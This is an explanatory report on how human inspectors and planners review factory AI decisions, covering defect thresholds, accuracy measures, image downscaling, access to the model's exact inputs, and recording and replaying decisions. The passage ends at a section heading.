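# Explanations and data access for people who review factory AI decisions

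## What a factory reviewer is asked to judge

Factories use artificial intelligence (AI) models for routine jobs such as judging from a photograph whether a product has a defect and scheduling waiting orders on the machines. A factory can let the model's output take effect directly, or it can have a reviewer accept or overrule it. The reviewer is an inspector when the output is a judgment about a photograph and a planner when it is a schedule. Reviewers often cannot follow how the model reached its output, and engineers have developed methods that add an explanation. Whether the explanation helps depends on what the reviewer has to decide and on whether anyone can tell afterwards if the decision was right.

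Image inspection is already common. In the survey for the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Shaping the AI-Powered Factory of the Future* (2025), 72% of responding companies used vision systems, often for quality control. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, found that AI adoption was highest in quality, at 62%. These figures measure adoption, and there seems to be no reliable count of how often a person checks the output before it takes effect. Most of what is known about review comes from descriptions of particular plants.

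### A circuit board at the inspection station

In 2021, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, that copied a real inspection job at the factory (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). A camera photographs a printed circuit board, and a model trained on images of faultless boards gives the photograph a quality score between 0 (almost certainly defective) and 100 (almost certainly faultless). A threshold of 90 turns the score into a suggestion, since the workers knew that a score below it meant a raised likelihood of a defect.

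Suppose a board scores 84. The reviewer sees its photograph, the score and a reference picture of a faultless board. They look for a component that is missing, wrong, faulty or mounted the wrong way round, then approve or reject the board. A rejected board counts as scrap. The workers had 35 minutes to review 200 boards, or about ten seconds each.

Someone chose 90 as the threshold. A higher threshold would flag more boards, including more good ones, and a lower one would let more defects through without a warning. In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) criticise earlier work on circuit-board inspection for discussing thresholds that seem to have been tuned on the same data used to report the results. A factory cannot do that, because it has to set the threshold before the boards arrive.

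On many electronics lines, a person reviews only the boards that a machine has flagged. In the setup Pfab and Rothering describe as the usual one, an optical inspection machine photographs each board straight after soldering, measures things such as the displacement or rotation of a part, and compares the measurements with limits set by a test engineer. Boards within the limits move on without anyone looking at them. The rest go to a manual inspection station, where operators find that many are fine after all. These "false calls" take up so much of the operators' time that researchers have tried placing a learned model between the machine and the station to filter them out. A defective board that the model wrongly passes is called a "slip" and never reaches the reviewer. Some lines add a person instead of a model. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning*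 (2023) describes a line where one operator labels each flagged pin good or bad and a second operator inspects those labelled bad.

The errors a reviewer can catch depend on which boards the reviewer sees. A worker who sees every board can catch defects that the model missed. An operator at the manual station sees only the boards that the model flagged as defective, so the operator can only confirm the defects or pass boards that the model flagged by mistake.

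Inspectors who see only flagged images can also come to trust the flags and confirm them all. To counter this, *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023), which covers sensors for a particle detector rather than a factory's product, mixed 10% normal images into the flagged set. Buntz (2026), in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections*, describes a more recent workflow at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that sorts images of ceramic weapons components so that the most suspicious come first. Inspectors see the raw image beside a coloured overlay of the suspected anomaly, then confirm or override. If neither the model nor the inspector can tell what the anomaly is, the part leaves the line for a manual examination.

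In other plants, the reviewer doesn't see a steady stream of items. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose a workflow in which the model labels samples continuously and people step in when they receive an alert or open the records for a spot check. Their position paper, *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, is based on two years of work with manufacturers and their suppliers.

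### An order on its way to the shop floor

A production schedule starts from records instead of a photograph. *Efficient Data-Driven Production Scheduling in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Balatsos, Liakos and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Pfizer, describes scheduling at a site that makes solid medicines taken by mouth. Each order has a due date and a fixed series of operations, and for many operations the records list several possible machines. Software takes a snapshot of all released orders, the machine calendars (weekends, holidays, planned maintenance) and the site's tables of cleaning times, which depend on which product follows which. A preparatory step assigns each operation to one machine. A solver, which is a program that searches for a schedule satisfying all the listed rules, then sets each operation's start and finish times. The solver is not a learned model,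 but the person who receives its schedule is in much the same position as someone who receives a learned model's output.

The planner gets the schedule as a chart with a row of bars for each machine. The Pfizer team intends for people at the site to review and approve such schedules under the site's existing procedures. After approval, the schedule goes to the shop floor, where operators act on it.

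A production plan may not stay valid for long. Grumbach and Görlitz (2026), in *APEX*, a preprint from the German scheduling company Qunevo, list breakdowns, late deliveries and urgent orders among the events that disrupt a plan. The planner has to reconcile each one with work already released. A machine can be free while the technician who prepares it is busy elsewhere. *APEX* also cites a 2022 case study by Eriksson and colleagues of a manufacturer whose planning software updated once a day. The software lagged behind changes during the day, and employees repeatedly overrode its plans. Some of the overrides were likely reasonable, since a plan built on morning data can be wrong by the afternoon.

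In Grumbach and Görlitz's system, the planner can type a request in ordinary language, and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passes it to the program that does the numerical search. All 24 test sessions passed independent checks, although they used a small, synthetic factory.

### Too complex to follow, or closed by the vendor

People call a model a black box either because it is too complex to understand or because its workings are secret, and the two problems have different remedies. An image model can have millions of adjustable numbers, and reading them all would not tell a reviewer why a board scored 84. Secrecy was a problem at the Pfizer site, where planners had moved from spreadsheets and wall boards to a commercial scheduling platform before the project began. Balatsos and colleagues criticize that platform for giving limited control over the shop-floor rules and limited transparency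 for analysis. The method inside such a product may be quite simple, but the customer still can't read it.

A model can be a black box because its vendor keeps it secret, because it is too complex to understand, or both. A contract can require the vendor to disclose what it holds, which ends the secrecy but does little about the complexity. Outside suppliers are common. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's survey, 41% of respondents mainly worked with a partner to put AI in place, 20% bought it and 25% built their own. Buying from outside doesn't prove that the vendor withholds anything, but it means the factory has to negotiate access.

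Some models need no added explanation because a person can read them directly. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, a European research project that ran until April 2025, gives decision trees and linear regressions as examples. A reader can follow a decision tree's yes-or-no questions to its answer and see how much weight a linear regression gives each input. The final step of the optical inspection machine is readable in the same way. If the limit for rotation is five degrees and the machine measured seven, the operator knows why the board is at the station and can dispute the measurement or the limit.

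Engineers explain a complex model's output with post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate method after the model has run. Senoner and colleagues describe several such methods, including one that fits a simple model to imitate the complex one and another that uses game theory to estimate how much each input contributed to the result. For images, engineers usually use a heatmap, which colours the regions that a method rates as important or abnormal.

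With a readable model, the reviewer reads the model that produced the output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second calculation, which can have its own errors. The reviewer may therefore see a poor explanation of a correct output or a convincing explanation of a wrong one. For this reason, the EXPLAIN Project recommends evaluating the output and the explanation separately, and adds that operators often do not see them as separate.

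Schedules don't fit this division well. Reviewers can inspect every rule in the Pfizer solver, which is why Balatsos and colleagues call their approach interpretable. But for 84 orders, the solver had 7,850 yes-or-no choices about which operation directly follows which. A planner can check that the resulting schedule respects the cleaning table, but can't retrace the search that led to that schedule rather than another.

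### Counting right and wrong decisions

A reviewer can make the error of accepting a wrong model output, which researchers call overreliance, or of overruling a correct one. Both errors are defined by whether the model's output was correct, but the factory ultimately cares about the product. Plain accuracy, the most common measure, is misleading for judging the product.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 parts are defective. A reviewer who approves everything without looking decides correctly on the 990 good parts and so scores 99% accuracy. Two other measures expose this reviewer. The detection rate is the share of truly defective products that the reviewer rejects, here 0 of 10, or 0%. Balanced accuracy averages that share with the share of good products approved:

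balanced accuracy = ½ × (defective products rejected ÷ all defective products + good products approved ÷ all good products)

For the reviewer who approves everything this gives ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%, which is what coin-tossing would achieve on average.

If a model correctly rejects 9 of the 10 defective parts and wrongly rejects 50 good ones, a reviewer who accepts every output gets the same results. A more active reviewer might overrule 42 of the model's rejections, rescuing 40 good parts but also passing 2 defective ones.

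| Reviewer | Defective parts rejected (of 10) | Good parts approved (of 990) | Accuracy | Detection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every part | 0 | 990 | 99.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Accepts every model output | 9 | 940 | 94.9% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Overrules 42 rejections, 40 of them rightly | 7 | 980 | 98.7% | 70% | 84.5% |

The active reviewer is right in 40 of 42 interventions and raises plain accuracy by almost four percentage points, but ships two more defective parts than a reviewer who always agrees with the model.

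Proportions like these are realistic. Pfab and Rothering reported a 99% imbalance toward false calls in the circuit-board data they used, which contained only items the inspection machine had already flagged. Senoner and colleagues used a less imbalanced set in their experiment, with 28 defective boards among 200. Approving every board would still have given 86% accuracy, and they excluded workers who did so from the main analysis.

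Balanced accuracy has a weakness of its own, which is that it treats a missed defect and a wasted good part as equally bad shares. Pfab and Rothering set a different target for their filter: it should remove at least 40% of the false calls while letting no more than 1% of the real defects slip. A filter that just meets both conditions has a balanced accuracy of 69.5%. One that removes 99% of false calls but lets 40% of the defects slip scores 79.5%, and no factory would want it. The detection rate has to stand beside the average. (The literature is also untidy about names. Senoner and colleagues count defective boards as "negatives", Pfab and Rothering count them as "positives", so a "false positive" in one paper is a missed defect and in the other a false alarm.)

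### Why a schedule is harder to score

All of these measures need a true answer to compare with. A circuit board has one, because it either works or doesn't, but the answer may not be known right away. Oppermann and colleagues note that quality problems often emerge later in the production cycle or after it.

Only some aspects of a schedule can be judged objectively right or wrong. A schedule is wrong if it breaks a rule, for example by putting two operations on one machine at the same time, and the Pfizer team wrote an automatic check for such violations. The check covers only the rules that someone has entered. According to *From Production Envelopes to Executable Schedules* (2025), commercial planning systems often use aggregate figures that hide conflicts between machines, and can produce plans that look profitable but that the shop floor cannot carry out.

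When several schedules break no rules, which one is better depends on the goal. When Balatsos and colleagues told the solver to finish 84 orders as early as possible, it produced a plan of 18.09 days with 48 late orders. When they added average lateness to the goal, the same orders took 18.67 days and 37 were late. Both plans are valid. A planner who prefers the second accepts about 14 more hours in exchange for 11 fewer late orders, which is a judgement about customers and costs. The solver also didn't prove that either plan was the best for its goal. When it reached its two-hour time limit, it had not ruled out a plan about 15% shorter than the 18.09 days.

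Waiting for the outcome is only of limited help in judging a schedule. The factory runs one schedule, so nobody learns how the rejected one would have done in the same week with the same breakdowns. Results also depend on earlier decisions. One of the 84 orders finished about 176 days late under a plan that lasted 18 days, so it was already more than five months overdue when the solver started.

Some researchers ask experts instead. In *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025), car industry specialists rated schedules on a ten-point scale and consistently scored them above eight. These ratings are evidence that the specialists liked the schedules, but they cannot show that a planner who overruled one would have been wrong.

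## What it means to see the same inputs as the model

A reviewer may disagree with a model because the two had different information. An inspector may be holding the board itself when the model was given a scaled-down photograph of it, and a planner may know about a breakdown that happened after the software read the machine records. The factory has to establish what data each judgment was based on before it can find out which one was wrong.

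A reviewer has same-input access if they can see the data the model used for the decision, unchanged since then. These are the data that reached the model after cropping, filtering and other preparation, which can remove much of what the camera or the factory's database recorded. The training data don't count, because they shaped the model before it received the inputs for this decision. The data must also be in a form the reviewer can understand. A list of 65,536 brightness values contains the same information as a grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels, but an inspector can use only the picture.

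A reviewer who sees the same inputs as the model can rule out some causes of its score. For example, a scratch that is absent from the input can't have affected the score. But the inputs alone don't show how the model used them. Many reviewers have more data than the model in one respect and less in another, and the extra data may or may not improve their decisions.

### From the part to the screen

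A product image exists in several versions, and people may mean any of them when they say the reviewer and the model had "the same inputs".

The physical part usually gives a reviewer the most information, because a person can tilt it, clean it and put it under a microscope. On the circuit-board line in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning*, the second operator examines suspect pins under a microscope and labels each one "False Scrap", meaning that it has no defect, or "Not Possible to Repair". The paper's model was meant to predict the first operator's label from the inspection machine's verdict and the amount and position of solder paste at each pin, which a machine measures before soldering. An operator and the model therefore judge the same pin from almost entirely different data.

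The part can also change between the photograph and the review. If a speck of dust raised the score and then fell off, the operator will find a clean board and no reason for the alarm.

Raw camera frames are the pictures as the sensor recorded them. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) presents a set of test images and uses an industrial camera that takes pictures of 3,648 by 5,472 pixels, or about 20 million pixels each.

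Few models can process that many pixels at once, so software crops and shrinks the frame into a smaller array of numbers. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced PatchCore, a method that compares small regions of an image with regions from faultless examples. Its default input is 224 pixels wide, so a square input has about a quarter of one percent of the pixels in that camera's frame. PatchCore's official code also cropped each image to the central 76.6% of its area, which removes a strip of about 6% of the width along every edge of a square image. *EfficientAD* (2023) disabled this cropping to make its comparison fair. The loss is harmless if the part sits well inside the frame, but *SuperAD* (2025) describes a newer set of test images, MVTec AD 2, in which some wall plugs have pieces missing at the image boundary.

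The array can also be a table of measurements instead of a picture. Pfab and Rothering's false-call filter reads a table of measurements that the inspection machine extracts for each solder pin. The table has 77 columns, including the time and the correct answer, neither of which the model may use as input. A photograph of the solder joint would help a reviewer judge the joint, but the reviewer would need the measurements to see the same inputs as the model.

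The picture on the reviewer's screen is another version of the image. Software often compresses it, and strong compression discards fine detail. A frame 4,000 pixels wide doesn't fit at full size on a display 1,920 pixels wide, so the reviewer sees it at less than half its resolution until they zoom in.

Some stations add colour to the picture. In *Virtual Verification Station From CIMS Enhances AOI Capabilities* (Matties, 2019), Vladi Kaplan of the equipment maker CIMS describes software that uses AI to simulate natural colour in images from the inspection machine. In *Streamlining Inspection and Verification* (Matties, 2020), he says that the pictures start as grey-level images and that operators can't tell them from video. The colours are the software's estimate, so an operator who takes a mark for oxidation because of its colour may be relying on something the camera never recorded. On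 the station described in 2020, the operator could check a doubtful spot by clicking on it to see live video of the real board.

### A scratch a tenth of a millimetre wide

Shrinking an image can remove a defect almost completely. Suppose a part 200 mm long spans 4,000 pixels in the raw frame. Each pixel covers 0.05 mm, so a scratch 0.1 mm wide is 2 pixels wide. Software then shrinks the frame to 256 pixels across. Each pixel now covers about 0.78 mm, and the scratch is about 0.13 pixel wide.

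| Width of the image | Length covered by one pixel | Width of the scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pixels (raw frame) | 0.05 mm | 2 pixels |
| 672 pixels | 0.30 mm | 0.34 pixel |
| 448 pixels | 0.45 mm | 0.22 pixel |
| 256 pixels | 0.78 mm | 0.13 pixel |
| 224 pixels | 0.89 mm | 0.11 pixel |

How much of the scratch remains visible depends on how the software shrinks the image. If it averages the pixels it merges, the scratch keeps about 13% of its contrast. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a scratch 80 levels darker than the surrounding metal becomes a line about 10 levels darker. That line might still be visible on a polished surface, but brushed metal would hide it. If the software instead keeps only one pixel in every 15 or 16, a scratch that runs along the pixel grid has about a one-in-eight chance of appearing at all. Averaging leaves a pit 0.1 mm across in both directions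 with less than 2% of its contrast (0.13 × 0.13).

A reviewer with the raw frame can zoom in and see a scratch two pixels wide. If the model approved the part, the reviewer has good reason to overrule it and also knows the likely cause of the error. A reviewer who gets only the 256-pixel image the model received will probably miss the scratch too, so their agreement with the model doesn't help establish whether the part is scratched. Reviewers therefore need the raw frame to judge the part and the shrunken image to judge the model.

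*Divide and Conquer* (2024) found that shrinking images to 256 by 256 pixels hid small defects that a model could detect at higher resolution. *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2025) still describes the resolution of existing detection methods as far below that of industrial cameras.

More pixels improve defect detection on average, but not always. Researchers often measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defective image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. *RADIOlogy* (2026) tested one method on seven industrial datasets. The method's AUROC rose from 89.6% at 224 pixels to 93.0% at 512, then fell slightly to 92.7% at 672. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) compared eight methods and found that going from 256 to 512 pixels raised AUROC for five and lowered it for three, in one case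 from 90.7% to 82.5%. These averages cover defects of many sizes, so they understate how much shrinking an image hurts detection of the smallest ones.

According to Zhang and colleagues, sharper images can hurt a model's performance because they contain fine surface texture that the model may misclassify as damage. Shrinking an image smooths that texture away.

One remedy is to cut the frame into tiles and run the model on each, so that a small defect keeps its size (*Anomalib*, 2022). In the example above, a square frame would need 16 × 16 = 256 tiles, each 256 pixels wide, and computing time would increase accordingly. A large defect, such as a break that crosses several tiles, may show up only in pieces. Zhang and colleagues therefore run both the tiles and a shrunken copy of the whole image, and keep the higher anomaly score at each point. To see the same inputs as that system, a reviewer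 would need the tiles and the shrunken copy.

### Other angles, other lights and the threshold

A station may take many pictures of one part, and the reviewer's screen may show only one of them. In the equipment used for *Real-IAD MVN* (2026), a robotic arm moves a camera to five positions around the object, and at each position the camera takes pictures under different lights. With four lights, that makes 20 pictures. Software combines them to work out which way each point of the surface faces.

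*Real-IAD Variety* (2025) points out that a defect can be invisible from some angles and clear from others. Suppose the model rejects a part because of a dent on its left side, but the reviewer's screen shows only the view from above. The part looks good to the reviewer, who overrules a correct rejection. The same mistake can happen when the model uses depth data that the reviewer can't see. *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2022) used a test set that pairs photographs with 3D scans, in which some defects, such as indentations, can be recognised only in the scan.

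Light can change the model's output even when the part stays the same. The MVTec AD 2 dataset shows its scenes under normal light, too little light, too much light and additional lamps. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) measured how a detection model's results shifted between these conditions. One change of lighting lowered AUROC by 5.07 percentage points for one version of the model and by 1.72 for another. These figures are uncertain because they come from a single training run and only a handful of good images per condition. The same lighting label could also mean different changes for different products, so a factory that wants to reconstruct a decision should record the lamp settings themselves.

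A reference picture of a good part is only sometimes one of the model's inputs. In the Siemens experiment by Senoner and colleagues, the picture was only an aid for the workers. Some other inspection programs compare each item with a stored reference. If that reference shows last year's version of the board, the program will flag every intentional change, and a reviewer who can see the reference will understand why.

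The threshold is easy to forget because software applies it after the model produces its score. A score of 84 triggers a warning if the threshold is 90, but not if it is 80. Pfab and Rothering note that engineers change the limits in optical inspection over time as they improve the process, so today's limit may not be the one that sent a board to the manual station.

A threshold can let through more defects over time even if nobody changes it. On average, two of the models that Pfab and Rothering built met their target of missing at most 1% of real defects in the test data. On data from later production, they missed between 5% and 15% on average. A reviewer who knows the threshold but not when someone last checked it may trust it too much.

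### What operators see at two kinds of station

In May 2026, Buntz described a review screen at Sandia National Laboratories that shows operators the raw image and the anomaly overlay side by side. Operators use it to confirm or override the model's finding. They can also zoom in, take measurements and attach a label such as "crack", which the laboratory can use to train later models. The screen replaces manual inspection, which takes up to an hour at a microscope for a single part.

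The images come from optical cameras, which record the surface, and from acoustic imaging, which detects cracks and voids deep inside the ceramic. They give the operator data that nobody could obtain by looking at the physical part.

In Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections*, Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer who leads the project, says operators will check whether the highlighted defects are real and catch any that the AI misses. At the time, staff were still installing the equipment and expected it to be running by early fall. Adamczyk told Buntz that manual inspection in industry is often about 80% effective and that the new system should find more than 99% of defects. The 99% figure is a goal, and Sandia has not yet shown that operators using the screen reach it.

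Operators may catch what the model missed by checking the raw image, if they look beyond the highlighted spots. Because the list starts with the most suspicious findings, an operator can reject a part after seeing only the first one. Passing a part safely takes longer, because a missed defect may be in an image near the end. Neither account gives the size of the images the models receive. If the software shrinks the images first, an operator who finds a missed crack can't tell from the raw image and the overlay whether the model misjudged the crack or the shrinking removed it.

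Electronics factories have had similar stations for years. *Verification of Inspection Results* (Kokott, 2017) describes one sold by Kokott's employer, the inspection company Goepel electronic. The operator sees the image of the suspected fault, side views of the part, a picture of a good board and a 3D view of the board or the solder joint. If the line has X-ray or solder-paste inspection, the operator can call up those images and measurements as well. According to Kokott, a skilled operator can usually decide without the physical board.

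More recent descriptions are similar. Viscom's *vVerify Software*, the current product page of another supplier, describes a screen where operators compare results outside the set tolerances with images of good and bad examples. According to an undated notice in the trade magazine Circuits Assembly, operators of a Viscom station can classify 95% of defects from the image alone. Kaplan claimed 90% for the CIMS station. These claims come from companies that sell the equipment, and an operator who can classify a defect quickly may still classify it wrongly.

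A review station can show an operator far more than the inspection machine used to flag the board. The machine might flag a part because it is rotated by seven degrees and the limit is five. An operator who sees five pictures but neither of those numbers may judge the joint correctly without knowing why the machine flagged the part.

### The data behind a schedule

A scheduling program uses a longer list of inputs: the orders, the operations each order requires, due dates, material stock, the status and calendar of every machine, and setup times (how long it takes to prepare a machine for the next product). It also uses objective weights, which set how much each goal counts, such as how many extra hours of production time are acceptable to avoid a late order. A planner who can't see the weights may mistake a deliberate trade-off for an error.

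As with images, the data change before they reach the program. At the Pfizer site, the preparatory step assigns each operation to one machine, which removes the alternatives before the solver starts. A planner would still see those alternatives in the site's records and might wonder why the solver left a suitable machine idle. For same-input access, the planner needs both the prepared file that went into the solver and the records it came from.

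The bigger difficulty is that the factory changes while the solver runs. Suppose the software copies the factory's data at 6:00 and the solver runs for two hours, which was the time limit at the Pfizer site. A packaging machine breaks down at 6:40, and a customer cancels an order at 7:15. At 8:10 the planner opens the finished plan next to a screen of live factory data. The plan still assigns work to the broken machine and includes the cancelled order.

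The planner has to change the plan either way. But if they think the solver had the live data, they will conclude that it ignores machine breakdowns, and they may stop trusting it or ask an engineer to repair a rule that works. If they can see the 6:00 data, they can tell that the solver treated the machine correctly and that they need to rerun the solver with new data.

Live data can also make a sensible plan look foolish. If a machine was broken when the model made its plan at 6:00, and a technician repaired it by 8:00, a reviewer who checks the live screen at 8:00 may see no reason for the plan to avoid that machine.

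Live screens also differ from the earlier data because updates arrive late. Some systems exchange data only once an hour or once a day. Workers may finish a job at 5:45 but not report it until 6:30, so a solver that runs at 6:00 still counts the job as unfinished. If a clerk later corrects the finishing time to 5:45, the history will look as if the solver had received the correct time. "As they stood when it decided" means the values that the solver received, including any errors since corrected. Many databases overwrite the old value when a new one arrives, and then nobody can recover it unless the factory saved a copy at 6:00.

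The planner also needs the live data, because the shop floor must carry out the plan under current conditions. A good screen would show both and mark every value that has changed since the software took its copy.

### Recording a decision and replaying it

A decision snapshot is a stored record of the inputs, settings, model version and output of one decision. The sources of difference described above determine which fields it needs.

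| Field | Image inspection | Production schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | Serial number, time of each picture, time of the decision | Number of the planning run, time of the data copy, time the solver finished |
| Original inputs | All raw frames with camera angle and lamp settings, depth scans, measurements | Orders, due dates, stock, machine status and calendars, setup times |
| Preparation | Crop, shrinking method and the resulting array | Machine assignments, filters and the resulting solver file |
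| Model | Version of the model, its supporting software and any reference images | Version of the solver, its rules and any learned model |
| Settings | Threshold and measurement limits | Objective weights, time limit, random seed |
| Output | Unrounded score, suggestion and any overlay | Full schedule, value of each goal, whether the solver proved the plan optimal |

The random seed is the starting number for any random choices in the search. The reviewer's decision and a note of what their screen showed should be stored with the snapshot.

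If a factory keeps only the shrunken image that the model received, nobody can later find out whether the original showed a defect that the shrunken one lost. Factories may still delete originals to save space, because an uncompressed colour image of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels takes up about 48 megabytes, and the 256-pixel version about 0.2 megabytes.

Replaying a decision tests whether its record is complete. An engineer loads the recorded model version and settings, runs the model on the stored inputs and compares the result with the stored output. The computer should have no connection to the factory's live databases. Otherwise the program may fetch the current threshold or stock level, and the engineer won't notice that the stored inputs lack the original value.

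The comparison has to use the unrounded score. Suppose a board originally scored 84 and the replay gives 71. With a threshold of 90, both scores lead to the same warning, even though something has changed. The engineer can narrow down the cause by comparing the newly prepared array with the stored one. The fault is in the cropping or shrinking if the arrays differ, and in the model or a later step if they match. Tiny differences can come from rounding on different hardware, so the factory should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept.

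A successful replay shows that the record was sufficient to reproduce this output on this computer. It doesn't show that the inputs were correct, since the camera may have photographed the wrong board. A replay can also succeed by luck. If the snapshot doesn't record how the image was shrunk, but the software still shrinks images the same way, the replay will match today and fail once an update changes the method. Factories should therefore replay some old decisions after every change to the software.

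Schedules are harder to replay. A solver that stops after two hours returns the best plan it has found by then. A faster computer may find a better one in that time, so a replay can produce a different plan even when the record is complete. Engineers can avoid this by stopping the solver after a fixed number of search steps and making it search in the same order every time. They can also run a weaker test by checking the stored plan against the stored data. If the plan breaks a recorded rule, or if its total lateness doesn't match the recorded value, then either the record or the solver is wrong.

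Some circuit-board stations already come close to replay. Goepel electronic's *Reliable failure detection and economical use of AOI* gives the example of a component from a second supplier that the inspection machine doesn't recognise and keeps rejecting. An authorised operator can change the test parameters at the station and re-examine the stored failures without fetching the boards. Viscom's software can check whether the current settings classify the stored defect images correctly. Both systems apply current settings to old images, which shows how the factory would decide today. To explain a decision from last month, the factory would also need to have stored the settings it used then.

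The workflow that Oppermann and colleagues propose saves each result with its time and, ideally, a confidence score. These records would be enough to list past decisions, but replaying them would also require the model version and the settings.

Both circuit-board suppliers describe re-examining stored images of boards that failed inspection. A factory that keeps images only of the boards its machine rejected can investigate false alarms, but if a customer returns a defective board that the machine passed, the factory will have no image of it to re-examine.

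## When the reviewer knows less or more than the model

The argument for giving reviewers the same input data as the model is that they need evidence besides the output itself to check it. Without that data, they can only accept the output or guess.

The first step is sound for most inspection work. If the screen shows only a score of 84 and a threshold of 90, the reviewer can't tell this board from any other board that scored 84. They may overrule the model more often because they know it is often wrong about this product, but they would be picking boards at random. A schedule is a partial exception, because a planner can see from the chart alone that a machine is double-booked, though not that the material for an order hasn't arrived.

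The second step is too strong. The model's inputs are evidence about the product, but they can be wrong, and the reviewer may have better evidence. An inspector who examines the board under a microscope can do more than accept the model's decision or guess, even without seeing the model's photograph. The conclusion holds only for reviewers who have no other way to find out the facts.

### When the inputs are wrong

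A smear on a camera lens can leave a grey patch on every picture. The model gives the boards low scores, and a reviewer who opens the pictures mistakes the patch for a stain and rejects good boards. A wrong stock count can mislead planners in the same way. Suppose the records list 400 housings, but someone scrapped 150 of them without recording it. The solver schedules an order that needs 300, and a planner who checks the schedule against the same records finds nothing wrong.

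A reviewer could easily catch both errors with another source. The last ten pictures would all show the patch in the same place, and checking the shelf would show whether the stock count was right. The model's inputs let a reviewer check how the model interpreted its data, but the reviewer needs another source to check the data itself.

A second opinion is also less useful when it relies on the same evidence as the first. Suppose the model misses 10 of 100 defects, and a reviewer who looks at every part misses a fifth of the defects visible to them. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, about 2 defects get past both. But if 6 of the model's 10 misses don't show in the picture, a reviewer who has only the picture will miss those 6 and about 1 of the other 4, so about 7 get through. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes a term for this correlation between human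 and model errors in its mathematical bounds on what such teams can achieve.

People can also read too much into agreement. Say that 20 of every 1,000 parts are defective, and that a certain dark line appears in the pictures of 40% of defective parts and 2% of good ones. The line is then 20 times as common among defective parts, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a defect by 20:

20 : 980 × 20 = 400 : 980, or a probability of about 29%

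If the model flags the part because of the line, and the reviewer sees the same line in the same picture, the probability is still 29%. A reviewer who counts the model's warning and their own look as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 20 twice and arrives at 89%.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and there is evidence of it in medicine. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists did not account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's predictions. They also gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) include correlation neglect in a general model of assisted decisions, where the benefit of AI assistance depends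 partly on how much the AI's recommendation adds to what the person already knows.

There seems to be no factory study of reviewers whose model ran on wrong inputs. The closest evidence comes from child welfare. In August 2016, Allegheny County in the United States gave its child-maltreatment hotline workers a model's risk score, from 1 to 20, for the children in each call. The workers decided which calls to investigate. A system fault made some database queries return zeros, so the model calculated some scores from wrong inputs. The workers could still open the correct records.

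In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The system labelled the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of those that received it by mistake.

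The workers also heard the call, so the study can't separate the effect of the records from that of the conversation. They had learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A factory could ask the same about inspectors who have never worked without a model.

The screen showed the workers only the score, not the values behind it. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, showing those values might have exposed the zeros, or it might have satisfied the workers and kept them from opening the original records. With access only to the model's inputs, the workers would have seen the zeros. They needed the correct records to judge the case, and both the records and the inputs to find the fault.

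### Five defects on the underside

We can calculate how much a reviewer loses by seeing only what the model saw. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 parts are defective, and that 5 of the 20 have a defect visible only on the underside, which the model's camera can't see from above the line. For simplicity, assume the model rejects 12 of the other 15 defective parts and no good parts.

| What the reviewer has | Defective parts they can find on evidence | Highest possible detection rate |
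|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict | 12 | 60% |
| The verdict and the picture from above | 15 | 75% |
| The part itself, which they can turn over | 20 | 100% |

A reviewer who sees only the picture can raise the detection rate above 75% by guessing, but this means rejecting many good parts. After the reviewer rejects the 15 visibly defective parts, 985 parts look good, and 5 of those are defective. To catch one of the 5 on average, the reviewer would have to reject 197 parts at random, 196 of them good. The detection rate would rise to 80%, but balanced accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 80%.

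*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes information asymmetry, where the person and the AI have different data, from capability asymmetry, where they process data differently. The picture adds 3 parts to the reviewer's possible total because of capability asymmetry, since a person may recognise a defect that the model misjudged. Turning the part over adds 5 more because of information asymmetry, since the model had no data about the underside.

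These are upper limits, and an actual reviewer would find fewer defects. Turning over 1,000 parts at five seconds each takes about 83 minutes, or almost 17 minutes for each of the 5 extra defects. That time is worth spending on a brake component but probably not on a bottle cap. The reviewer may also mistake harmless marks on the underside for damage. If they wrongly reject 3% of the good parts this way, they scrap about 29 good parts to catch 5 defective ones.

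The gain disappears at a station where reviewers see only flagged parts, because the model approved all 5 parts with a defect on the underside, so they never reach a reviewer. The factory would have to send approved parts to the reviewer as well, or install a second camera below the line. The second camera would give the model the missing data, and nobody would have to turn over 1,000 parts by hand.

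### House prices with and without a photograph

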